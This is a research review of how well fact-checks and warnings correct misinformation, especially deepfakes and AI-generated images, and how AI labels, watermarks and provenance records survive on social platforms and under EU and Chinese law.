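Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original code and reproduced the main results, though they found discrepancies in some further checks. The disagreement is over what "not successful" means, not over the arithmetic. Butler and colleagues have the better case, because most readers will take the phrase to mean that belief didn't fall. Of 52 papers that cited the 2023 analysis, they counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín accept only 6 of the 18. They excluded papers that cited the combined figure, including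 one that used it to call debunking ineffective on average, which is the misreading Butler and colleagues feared.

Chan and Albarracín are right that a correction effect of 0.39 can still leave half of the false belief in place. If the rumor is a frightening one about a neighbor, that may be enough to keep people from speaking to him.

### Corrections fade

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes or hours. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments that followed a total of 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks.

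A correction's effect can fade in two ways. Suppose that people who saw only the bridge rumor rated the chance of a collapse at 70 and those who also saw the correction rated it at 40, but two weeks later the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 5. The corrected group may have forgotten the correction and gone back to 65, so that they believe the rumor almost as much as people who never saw the correction. Or everyone may have stopped thinking about the bridge, and the two groups are at 20 and 15. The correction then has little effect because few people still believe the rumor.

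In the same experiments, the effects could last longer if people received "accuracy reminders," which bring the correction back to mind. This fits selective retrieval, since a reminder supplies no new explanation. How long a correction has to last depends on the rumor. On the night of the Lancashire earthquake, it had to last until trains ran again, but a family accused of eating a neighbor's cat needs it to last for years.

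### Detail, sources and order

Detailed corrections usually work better than simply stating that a claim is false. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) called such simple statements largely ineffective when it announced the 2017 analysis. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* recommends a replacement explanation about as complex as the original claim and reports that longer refutations seem to work better than one-sentence ones.

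However, Chan and colleagues found that detailed corrections were associated with both more correction and more persistence of the false belief. They compared different experiments, so the detail may not have caused either. For example, researchers may write longer corrections for claims that are harder to dislodge. Detail could also keep the claim in people's minds while giving them better reasons to reject it.

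Their analysis also showed that corrections worked less well, and false beliefs persisted more, when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the claim. This matters in close-knit groups, where members discuss rumors and work out explanations together. If five neighbors spend an evening discussing why men in a van were photographing houses, a correction has to address all of their theories. People who read the same story alone in a laboratory have less time to come up with theories.

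The way a correction looks or sounds seems to matter less. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites evidence that rude, neutral and sympathetic corrections work equally well, and that it makes no difference whether they seem to come from an algorithm or another user. But *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed corrections more when the source seemed expert and honest, and that the label "fact-check" also helped.

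Researchers have argued for years about whether a correction should start with the myth or the fact. Starting with the myth might help people notice the conflict and leave the fact freshest in memory, while starting with the fact might shape how they read the myth. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared the two orders in four experiments, three of which also tested the facts alone. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science and then a correction. On a five-point scale of accurate beliefs, the averages were 3.54 for myth first, 3.64 for fact first and 3.50 for facts only, too close to show that any format worked better.

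Order did affect answers to one question in that experiment. People who saw the myth first estimated that 77 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with 89 percent for those who saw the fact first. The text gave the correct figure as 97 percent. Across all four experiments, however, Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that order made little difference as long as the key elements were present. They advise fact-checkers to focus more on reaching the people who hold the false belief than on order.

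A popular compromise is the "truth sandwich," which puts the myth between two statements of fact. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* describes two experiments on cancer myths, with 1,046 people in total. Both the sandwich and a correction that started with the myth worked very well.

### Why backfire is rare

The interest in order came partly from a fear that repeating a myth to correct it would make it more familiar and so more believable. Repetition does make claims seem truer, so the fear was reasonable. The fear rested heavily on a study by Ian Skurnik and colleagues. Half an hour after reading a leaflet-style list of vaccine "myths vs. facts", people in the study had less favorable attitudes to vaccination than people who had seen no list. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that the study is widely cited but remains unpublished, which makes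 it hard to evaluate.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. One team tested younger and older adults for up to three weeks, and belief in the myths never rose above its level before the correction. The team also found that confirming a fact changed beliefs for longer than rejecting a myth did. This suggests that the effect of saying "people use all of their brain" should last longer than that of saying "it's false that people use only 10 percent of their brain." Likewise, "Carlisle Bridge is standing and trains are running" should have a longer-lasting effect than "the bridge hasn't collapsed."

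Repeating the myth can even help. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* found that people updated their beliefs more, and remembered corrections better, when the correction reminded them of the false claim. One likely reason is that the reminder helps people notice that the correction contradicts something they already believe.

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported another kind of backfire, in which corrections could strengthen false beliefs among people whose politics those beliefs suited. A 2023 paper that Chan and Albarracín quote describes a growing consensus that corrections make people's beliefs more accurate even when the false belief suits their politics. But Chan and Albarracín's own 2023 analysis found that corrections worked better on issues that weren't politically polarized.

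These experiments mostly tested people who had already heard the false claim. In a closed group, some members will first hear of a rumor from the message correcting it. They are unlikely to end up believing it as much as people who heard it stated as fact, but they might otherwise never have heard it. Correcting a rumor in the group where it appeared, repeating the claim if necessary, is therefore probably safer than forwarding the correction to other groups as a precaution.

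## Is a belief backed by a fake picture or video harder to correct?

Corrections seem to reduce belief in a false claim about as much when the claim comes with a fake picture or video as when it is only text, though few experiments have compared the two directly. More people may still believe the claim after a correction if the fake convinced more people to begin with. The harm is hardest to undo when the fake makes a person look guilty of something, because viewers may think worse of that person even when they know the footage is fake.

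### A faked confession

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can ignore a video they know to be fake. They made a one-minute clip that appeared to be secretly filmed in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admits to taking a bribe. In one version, an actor played Carter. In another, they used face-swapping software to give him a different actor's face. The control group saw a third version, in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

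In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans each watched one version. Before the clip, some read a specific warning that someone had flagged this video as a deepfake. Others read a generic warning, which told them only to be aware that deepfakes exist, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), where 0 meant "impossible to say." These are the average ratings:

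| What people saw | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real actor's confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | | |

Using the same formula as for the warehouse fire, the share of the fake's influence that remained after the specific warning is

(0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 0.37

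or about 37 percent. This falls within the range of 31 to 53 percent that the 2017 analysis by Chan and colleagues implies for corrections of false information in general. It is an imprecise figure, because only 34 people saw the fake with the specific warning. The 0.91-point gap between them and the control group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 points, which would put the share between about 10 percent and two-thirds.

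The generic warning worked almost as well as the specific one, leaving about 42 percent of the clip's influence, even though it made people no more likely to think the clip was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real actor's confession. So a warning works partly by making people warier of whatever they see next. When the researchers attached the specific warning to the real confession, it removed about 36 percent of the confession's influence. A guilty official could exploit this by calling a genuine recording fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

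Participants read the warning before watching the video. In a family chat, people usually see the fake first and learn that it is fake hours later, if at all. Viewers who know in advance can discount the content while watching, so a later correction could leave more than 37 percent.

### People who believed the warning

The warned participants who called Carter guilty may not have believed the warning. To check, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 47 people who had read either warning, seen the fake and said they thought it was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, still above the control group's −0.29, so about 30 percent of the fake's influence remained. Twenty-one of the 47 called Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason, compared with 5 of 48 in the control group.

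The first experiment compared the specific warning with the control clip. Of the 75 people who saw the fake with the warning, 52 thought it was fake. Those 52 gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as all 75, so accepting the warning made no visible difference. The warned group also rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable for public office than the control group did.

The researchers could not randomly assign people to believe the warning, so those who believed it may differ from those who did not. In the first experiment, run in November 2022, 32 of the 52 people who believed the warning pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, while 22 mentioned the warning. As fakes lose their flaws, fewer viewers will be able to confirm a warning for themselves.

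The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a clip made entirely with generative AI, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses that someone saw her eating a burger. The average rating was 2.00 among people who saw a real actor's version without a warning and 1.04 among people who saw the fake with a specific warning. The experiment had no control clip, but if people who knew nothing about the influencer would have answered "impossible to say," about half of the confession's influence remained despite the warning.

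### Were participants just following the story?

John Carter is fictional, so there is no fact about whether he took a bribe. Participants who learned that the video of him was fake may have treated it as the plot, just as people who watch a murder in a film don't conclude that the character is innocent because the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, but they point out that participants had to explain their ratings and that none of the explanations showed confusion about the fictional setup. That only partly answers the objection, because participants would probably have written that Carter admitted taking the bribe whether they took the clip as plot or as evidence.

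Excluding people who failed an attention check may also have enlarged the effect. The check asked where Carter said the money was hidden, which he reveals in the last few seconds, and the second experiment excluded 49 people for failing it. Anyone who stopped listening because of the warning would have failed, so the warned group may have contained too few of the people on whom the warning worked best.

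A warning that a video is fake also leaves open whether the person in it is guilty. A reasonable viewer would go back to not knowing, like the control group, rather than conclude that he is innocent. The control group is therefore a fair comparison.

### A faked witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run that left a mother in the hospital with broken ribs and a head injury. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a local podcast, who said she had seen the driver and recognized him as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. This resembles a neighborhood rumor more than a confession does, because a third person makes the accusation and the accused never appears.

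The warning was also stronger than Clark and Lewandowsky's. It told viewers that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false," and it stayed on screen for at least five seconds. The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but they were still well above those given by people who had read only the briefing. The test statistics for the first experiment imply that about 60 percent of the video's influence remained.

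Spearing and colleagues expected the warning to work better if viewers also had reason to doubt the witness. In the first experiment, they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research found that people tend to trust foreign accents less. Instead, viewers rated Whittaker as more guilty when she had an Indian accent, and they were less likely to think the video was fake. One possible reason is that British viewers can more easily hear when an artificial British voice sounds wrong.

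In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Here are the approximate shares of influence that the test statistics imply, counting the unwarned viewers who heard about the doctor as 100 percent and people who saw no video as zero:

| Witness | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | 100% | 68% |
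| Socialite with fraud convictions | 60% | 48% |

The warning removed about 32 points when the witness was a doctor but only about 12 when she was the socialite, probably because viewers had already discounted much of what the socialite said. So discrediting the witness did not make the warning more effective, but it did reduce belief in Whittaker's guilt. Combining it with the warning worked better than either alone, though about half of the video's influence remained.

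Discrediting the witness would also be unfair outside a laboratory, because the woman in a deepfake may be a real person who never made the accusation. If members of a neighborhood group respond to the clip by saying that she always exaggerates, they damage the reputation of a victim of the fake.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers kept relying on the video because, once they ruled out Whittaker, they had nobody else to blame for the crash. Researchers think the same kind of gap in the story leads people to keep blaming the paint and gas in the warehouse experiments. Such a gap explains Clark and Lewandowsky's results less easily, because if the confession is fake, there may have been no bribe to explain. So either a second process is at work, such as a bad impression that remains after people reject its cause, or some of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were answering according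 to the video's story.

### False headlines with AI pictures

Rumors in closed groups often come with still pictures and often concern events rather than someone's guilt. The best evidence on such rumors comes from *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, which reports an experiment with 212 Americans. The researchers paired 20 AI-generated pictures with false headlines about subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters, and 20 real photographs with true headlines. Participants rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They then rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10, read a correction or confirmation, and rated their belief again. A week later, the researchers asked them which headlines had been corrected.

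If two pictures were otherwise rated alike but one scored five points higher for realism, average belief in its false headline was about 1.8 points higher. If it instead scored five points higher for how much evidence it gave, belief was about 1.5 points higher. Corrections lowered belief in the false headlines from 4.14 to 2.13. After correction, belief was no higher for headlines whose pictures were realistic or gave strong evidence, and people were no worse at remembering those corrections a week later.

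This seems to be good news, but the experiment has several weaknesses as a test of whether pictures resist correction:

- The researchers did not randomly assign how realistic a picture was. They used participants' own ratings, so a trusting person may have found both the picture and the headline more convincing. They also wrote each headline to fit its picture, and some headlines may simply have been more plausible.
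- Participants saw the headlines with pictures the first time and without them the second. Some of the drop of about two points may have come from removing the pictures.
- The researchers asked for the second rating "based on the information they received," which invites people to repeat the correction.
- Nobody rated the false headlines without having seen them before, so there is no baseline from which to calculate the share of belief that remained.

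Another, less obvious problem is that the researchers tested whether realistic pictures left more belief behind by comparing headlines that people had believed equally at the start. But the main effect of a realistic picture is to raise that initial belief. Suppose a more realistic picture raises belief in its headline to 7 and a less realistic one raises it only to 4, and corrections bring belief down to 3 and 2. The more realistic picture has left an extra point of belief, yet this method could count it as no harder to correct, because other headlines that started at 7 also ended at 3. The result does suggest that a realistic picture adds no resistance to correction beyond making people believe the headline more.

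### Text and pictures, corrected side by side

A fairer test would randomly assign people to see the same false claim with or without a picture, then correct it for half of each group. Researchers have run a few experiments of this kind. In the study of false stories about flight MH370 and the war in Ukraine, Hameleers and van der Meer also gave some participants a fact-check, which lowered the credibility of the text, the AI image and the out-of-context video, with no significant difference between them.

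That is the most direct evidence that a correction works as well on a synthetic image as on text, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed an advantage for text of more than a third of a standard deviation. The whole effect of a useful correction may be no larger than that. Participants also rated the article's credibility, not whether they believed a missile had hit the plane.

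Equal effects can also hide unequal remainders. Suppose people who never heard a rumor give it a 10 percent chance of being true, people who read it as text give it 40, and people who see it with a picture give it 60. A fact-check then takes 20 points off both:

| | Before the fact-check | After | Share of influence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 | 20 | 10 / 30 = 33% |
| Text with picture | 60 | 40 | 30 / 50 = 60% |

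A study would report that the fact-check worked equally well for both formats, even if people who saw the picture still thought the rumor twice as likely to be true as people who read the text did. This difference matters more for a fake picture of a local bridge, which could be the main reason anyone believes the story, than for the MH370 story, where the two formats were about equally credible before the correction.

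An earlier experiment, *A picture paints a thousand lies* (2020), tested false posts about school shootings and refugees on 1,404 Americans. Participants found posts with pictures slightly more credible than text alone, whatever the source. Fact-checks helped, even among people whose politics or attitudes might have made them reject the correction. The pictures predate today's image generators, but a fake that people can't tell from a photograph should affect them much as a photograph does.

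Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people false text or video suggesting that a politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos, whether made with AI or ordinary editing, substantially damaged the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for him or her, but the text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage from the videos and in some cases eliminated it.

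On this evidence, a fake video does more harm than text, but a correction can still undo most of that harm. The evidence does not show whether the video was harder to correct than the text, because the text did too little damage to correct, and its denominator in the formula would be close to zero.

### Repairing a reputation

Another large study found that fact-checks did not repair politicians' reputations. Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber describe experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, they surveyed more than 3,000 adults three times within a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake.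 The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to attack immigrants.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician, probably because opponents already had a low opinion of them. Viewers did not agree more with what the politicians seemed to say. Americans who saw the clip twice thought even less of Pelosi but did not find it more believable.

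Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check right after the video. It made them less likely to believe the footage, but it did nothing to restore the politicians' reputations. Others read advice on spotting false news before the video, but it had almost no effect on any outcome. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

The fact-checks may have failed because they rebutted the wrong claim. Petrova describes them as refuting the statements in the videos, but explaining why it is wrong to sympathize with the rioters doesn't clear Pelosi of having done so. That would take proof that she never said it. The fact-checks also had little room to increase doubt. Most viewers already suspected a fake, so believing the speech was real was not the main reason they thought less of her. In the *Beyond Credibility* experiment, too, a deepfake that people did not find credible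 worsened their view of a politician.

Dan's result may be more hopeful because her fakes suggested ordinary scandals. A viewer who believes that a politician took a bribe has a clear reason to change their mind on learning that he didn't, but a viewer who disliked seeing the Pelosi clip and never believed it has no belief to give up. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different politicians and fact-checks.

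### Accusations without pictures

Text alone can damage a reputation in a way that survives correction. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed Americans mock social media posts about many fictional candidates. For some candidates, one post made an accusation of misconduct and the next refuted it. For others, neither post contained an accusation. People rated the candidates whom the posts had accused and cleared lower than those whom nobody had accused. The gap was about half a standard deviation immediately and about a quarter after half an hour. (Because each person rated both kinds of candidate, these figures aren't directly comparable with effects between separate groups.)

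In the second experiment, the gap was still about a quarter of a standard deviation two days later, and people were less likely to choose a cleared candidate in a mock election. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because the gap remained when Cohen and colleagues counted only the candidates whose posts, including the refutation, people later recognized correctly. Like the people who accepted the deepfake warning, participants seem to have known that the accusation was false and still rated the candidate lower. People who said they trusted their intuition, those who knew less about digital media, and younger people did this most.

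In some other experiments, retracted claims about people did no lasting damage. *Did he or didn't he?* reports that the claim about John's behavior kept its influence in one experiment and lost it entirely in the other two. It also reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people fully forgave a fictional student after learning that he had not slapped his girlfriend. In another, a retracted claim that a candidate had taken money from a convicted felon still hurt the candidate, but only among supporters of the opposing party. In a third, a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected how people judged a patient after it was retracted.

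Accusations may last when they fit what people already believe, for instance that politicians on the other side are corrupt. The mixed results about John count against this, because those experiments included a detail that fitted each accusation. Spearing and colleagues suggest instead that accusations last when they concern a specific incident that still needs explaining. Cohen and colleagues' results on candidates don't clearly support either idea, because the posts mostly gave no party and the alleged misconduct wasn't needed to explain anything else. Voters may apply a harsher standard to politicians than to John, and treat even a refuted scandal as a reason to prefer someone else.

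### When the accused is a neighbor

None of these experiments tested a synthetic still picture of someone the group's members know, such as a local teenager breaking into a car, although this is the case closed groups are most likely to face. The fakes that accused people were videos in which the person or a witness speaks, while the AI stills illustrated headlines about events. A still has no spoken confession or testimony, so it may leave a weaker impression than a video, but it also has no unnatural voice or awkward movement for members to notice.

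Members who know the teenager also know more about him than the participants knew about the men they were judging. Most participants learned about John Carter or Christian Whittaker within a few minutes, and the accusation was the most striking thing they knew about him. A neighbor who has watched the boy grow up can weigh a fake against years of ordinary behavior. But neighbors who like him, like Pelosi's supporters, start with the highest opinion, so theirs can fall the furthest.

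The damage to Pelosi and Buma faded within a week, during which the researchers showed the clips at most twice. In a village, the picture may come up again whenever a car goes missing, and each time some people will remember the accusation before they remember it was false.

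## How does an "AI-generated" label get onto an image, and how often is it missing?

A label that stayed with a fake picture could remind people that it is synthetic each time it resurfaces, but few AI labels can do this. Platforms display the label next to the picture, so it usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot or sends the picture through a messaging app. Many fakes never get a label. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched for posts using words such as "flood" and "war" and identified 43 realistic fakes, only 14 of which had an AI label.

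Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for a photo of his town's bridge with one side collapsed. He posts it on Instagram, where a neighbor screenshots it and sends the copy to a WhatsApp group. Instagram could learn that the picture is synthetic from a signed record in the file, a hidden watermark, software that examines the picture, or the man himself.

### A signed record in the file

ChatGPT, like many other image generators, attaches a record of origin to its pictures. The record follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the record as a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The tool's maker adds a digital signature, much like the ones that secure websites, so that software can detect changes to the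 statements. Some cameras also sign their photographs, beginning with a Leica model in 2023.

A valid signature proves that the signer made these statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the picture shows a real event. If somebody photographed a good print of the fake bridge with a signing camera, the record would correctly show that the camera took the picture. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the C2PA standard protects only part of the file against tampering, and that its advocates have sometimes overstated what it can do.

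For rumors, the bigger problem is that the record is easy to lose. It is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms drop it when they process an upload. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a picture is real. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms could treat a missing record as suspicious only if genuine photographs carried one too, and most don't.

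### A hidden watermark

A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the picture itself that people can't see but software can detect. Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in files from Google's Gemini, OpenAI and the video company Runway.

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive changes that destroy a signed record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that watermarks withstand more modifications than C2PA records, and that a watermark can include a pointer to the full record. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted test files on social media and then downloaded them. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own marks. Full Fact found an OpenAI watermark in the picture of migrants on the M62 after it had circulated on Facebook.

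A watermark shows that a picture probably came from a particular company's tool. If someone uses a generator that doesn't add a watermark, there is none to detect. A forger could also copy the watermark from a synthetic picture into a genuine photograph to make it look fake, although *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes this as difficult.

Someone also has to check for the watermark, which isn't always possible. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in August 2026 that it found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. Visible marks don't need a detector, but they are easy to miss or crop out. Among the posts Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, 14 synthetic items carried only a small Gemini mark in the bottom corner.

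### Software that examines the picture

If a picture has no mark, software can look for signs of AI in the picture itself. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on the 10,866 synthetic images from 2023 to 2025 in their collection of flagged X posts, along with an equal number of miscaptioned photographs. Three of the systems were specialized detectors and three were general AI models that can interpret images. All six caught fewer fakes over time. These are the results for four of them:

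| System | Type | Synthetic images caught, early 2023 | Synthetic images caught, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | specialized | 75% | 39% |
| BFree | specialized | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | general | 61% | 46% |

The share of real photographs that the systems wrongly called synthetic stayed fairly steady, at 15 to 31 percent depending on the system, so the decline came from missed fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute it to better image generators, which leave fewer of the traces that older detectors learned to recognize. By late 2025, RINE was right only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

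False alarms matter even more on a real platform, where most pictures aren't synthetic. GPT-5-mini had the fewest, wrongly flagging 15 percent of the real photographs, and it caught 55 percent of the fakes. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were synthetic, it would flag 55 of them and about 135 of the 900 real photographs, so about seven in ten of its labels would be wrong.

These results may make detection look somewhat worse than it is. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted the images largely automatically, so some of the "synthetic" ones may have been real and vice versa. Newer models may also detect synthetic images better, though image generators have improved too.

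YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators can remove the labels this system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This protects people whose genuine videos are wrongly labeled, but pranksters can also use it to remove correct labels.

### The uploader's own label

Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let users label their own posts as AI-generated. TikTok and YouTube require the label for realistic AI content, but X does not. Instagram requires it for realistic video and audio but not for still images. Facebook has the same rule, according to Meta help pages quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The man with the fake bridge could therefore post the image in a Facebook neighborhood group without a label and break no labeling rule, though other rules on misleading posts might still apply.

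This kind of label proves only that the uploader chose to add it. Uploaders added 42 percent of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and 37 percent of those on TikTok. Someone who wants others to believe a fake has an obvious reason to leave the label off, while people with nothing to hide have little reason to.

### How many labels are missing

Auditors can test a platform by uploading pictures they know to be synthetic and counting the labels. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labeled 169 of 516 AI posts, or 33 percent. Google and Meta often missed material from their own AI tools. The publication ran a second audit in March 2026, which it describes in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. On September 21, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools, all showing a person walking down a street,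 and checked for labels a day later. The shares of uploads that each platform labeled were:

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

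Instagram's improvement is plausible, but it may be smaller than it looks, because the two tests used different tools and the second was small. In March, Meta's image generator marked its pictures with a plain metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* concluded that Instagram seemed to check only the plain field. By September, Instagram was labeling pictures from Google and OpenAI, so it had probably begun to read C2PA records.

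Other labels were missing for similar reasons. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the plain field, so it labeled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read OpenAI's records but not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard. In September, auditors could detect marks in 15 of the 17 test files with free tools, yet the platforms missed 23 of the 59 uploads. The ChatGPT picture got a label on Instagram and X but not on TikTok.

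Upload tests are close to a best case for labeling, because the auditors post original files from well-known tools. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. They found 43 fakes, of which 14 (33 percent) were labeled. With so few fakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly half. Much of the sample was video, and platforms may treat still pictures differently.

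That count probably leaves out the most convincing fakes, because the researchers included only posts with clear signs of AI or other manipulation. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs did have an AI label. Labels can also be easy to overlook. On Instagram, only 60 percent of AI labels were visible on the post itself, and readers had to open the description to see the rest.

### From Instagram to the group chat

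In the September test, Instagram labeled ChatGPT's picture, so it would probably label the fake bridge too. But the label is part of Instagram's page, so the neighbor who takes a screenshot may crop it out, and the screenshot has no signed record. WhatsApp then usually compresses the picture. The watermark may survive these changes, but members won't know about it unless one of them runs the picture through a checking tool.

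Downloading the picture instead might not help, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files. If the man sent the ChatGPT file straight to the group, Instagram would never check it. WhatsApp's encryption would not prevent a check on his phone, where the app can read the file before sending it.

None of these audits tested WhatsApp or private Facebook groups, so nobody knows what share of the synthetic pictures there arrive without a label. It is probably higher than on public platforms, because each screenshot or upload can remove the evidence that a picture is synthetic. A member who suspects the bridge picture can check it with Google's or OpenAI's tool. If the tool finds a watermark, the picture is almost certainly synthetic, but a picture with no detected watermark may still have come from another generator.

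### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires most of this marking in the European Union and China, but the two treat ordinary users differently. China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025. The official text, in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides for both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Users must declare synthetic content they post, and platforms must verify and preserve labels, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Indicator reported in March 2026 that India, South Korea, Vietnam and California had also approved labeling rules or would soon bring them into force. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies to put machine-readable marks on what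 their generators produce and professional users to disclose deepfakes, including realistic fakes of places and events. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose generators were already on the market until December 2 to add the marks, a delay that has now ended. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists labels as one way for large platforms to reduce serious risks but doesn't require them. The AI Act doesn't cover people who make deepfakes and share them on social media in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. In the EU, OpenAI would therefore have to mark the picture of the bridge, but the man who shared it would not have to tell his neighbors that it was fake.

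## Do "AI-generated" labels reduce belief?

AI labels slightly reduce belief in false claims that come with synthetic images, and they reduce sharing even less. They also make people a little more trusting of unlabeled pictures, which is a problem because platforms miss many synthetic images.

### Origin and truth

An AI label indicates where a picture came from, but someone reading a rumor mostly wants to know whether the event happened. AI images and false rumors often go together, because a person who invents an event has no photograph of it. But a villager could use AI to illustrate a genuine flood warning, and the label would still be correct. The Bradford stabbing hoax used a real photograph with a false story.

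How much a label should change someone's mind depends on how much evidence the picture gave them. If you believe that Carlisle Bridge has collapsed only because you saw the picture, then after learning that the picture is synthetic, you should believe it only as much as you would have without the picture. If the picture was only an illustration, such as Trump cuddling a duck, it gave you no evidence, so the label shouldn't change your belief. The main experiments on labeled images had no group that read the claims without pictures, so they can show that a label lowers belief, but not whether belief falls to the level it would have had without the picture.

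### The wording of the label

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw a small banner under the picture. Everyone rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated their belief in the post's claim.

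The October 2023 experiment compared four labels. "AI-generated" and "Artificial" described how someone had made the picture. "Manipulated" suggested deception, and "False" came with a note that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the post. In December, the researchers tested descriptions of the picture's origin and a warning that it could mislead people, separately and together. This is how much each label changed belief, in standard deviations, compared with no label:

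| Wording | October 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 | about −0.23 |
| Artificial | about −0.20 | not tested |
| Manipulated | −0.27 | not tested |
| False | −0.23 | not tested |
| Altered | not tested | about −0.17 |
| Misleading | not tested | about −0.21 |
| Altered and misleading | not tested | −0.28 |
| AI-generated and misleading | not tested | −0.34 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from averages that Wittenberg and colleagues give.)

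Every label reduced belief, but none did so by much. If we compared a randomly chosen person who saw no label with one who saw the "AI-generated" label in October, the person who saw no label would have the stronger belief about 54 times in 100. For the combined label in the last row, this would happen about 60 times in 100.

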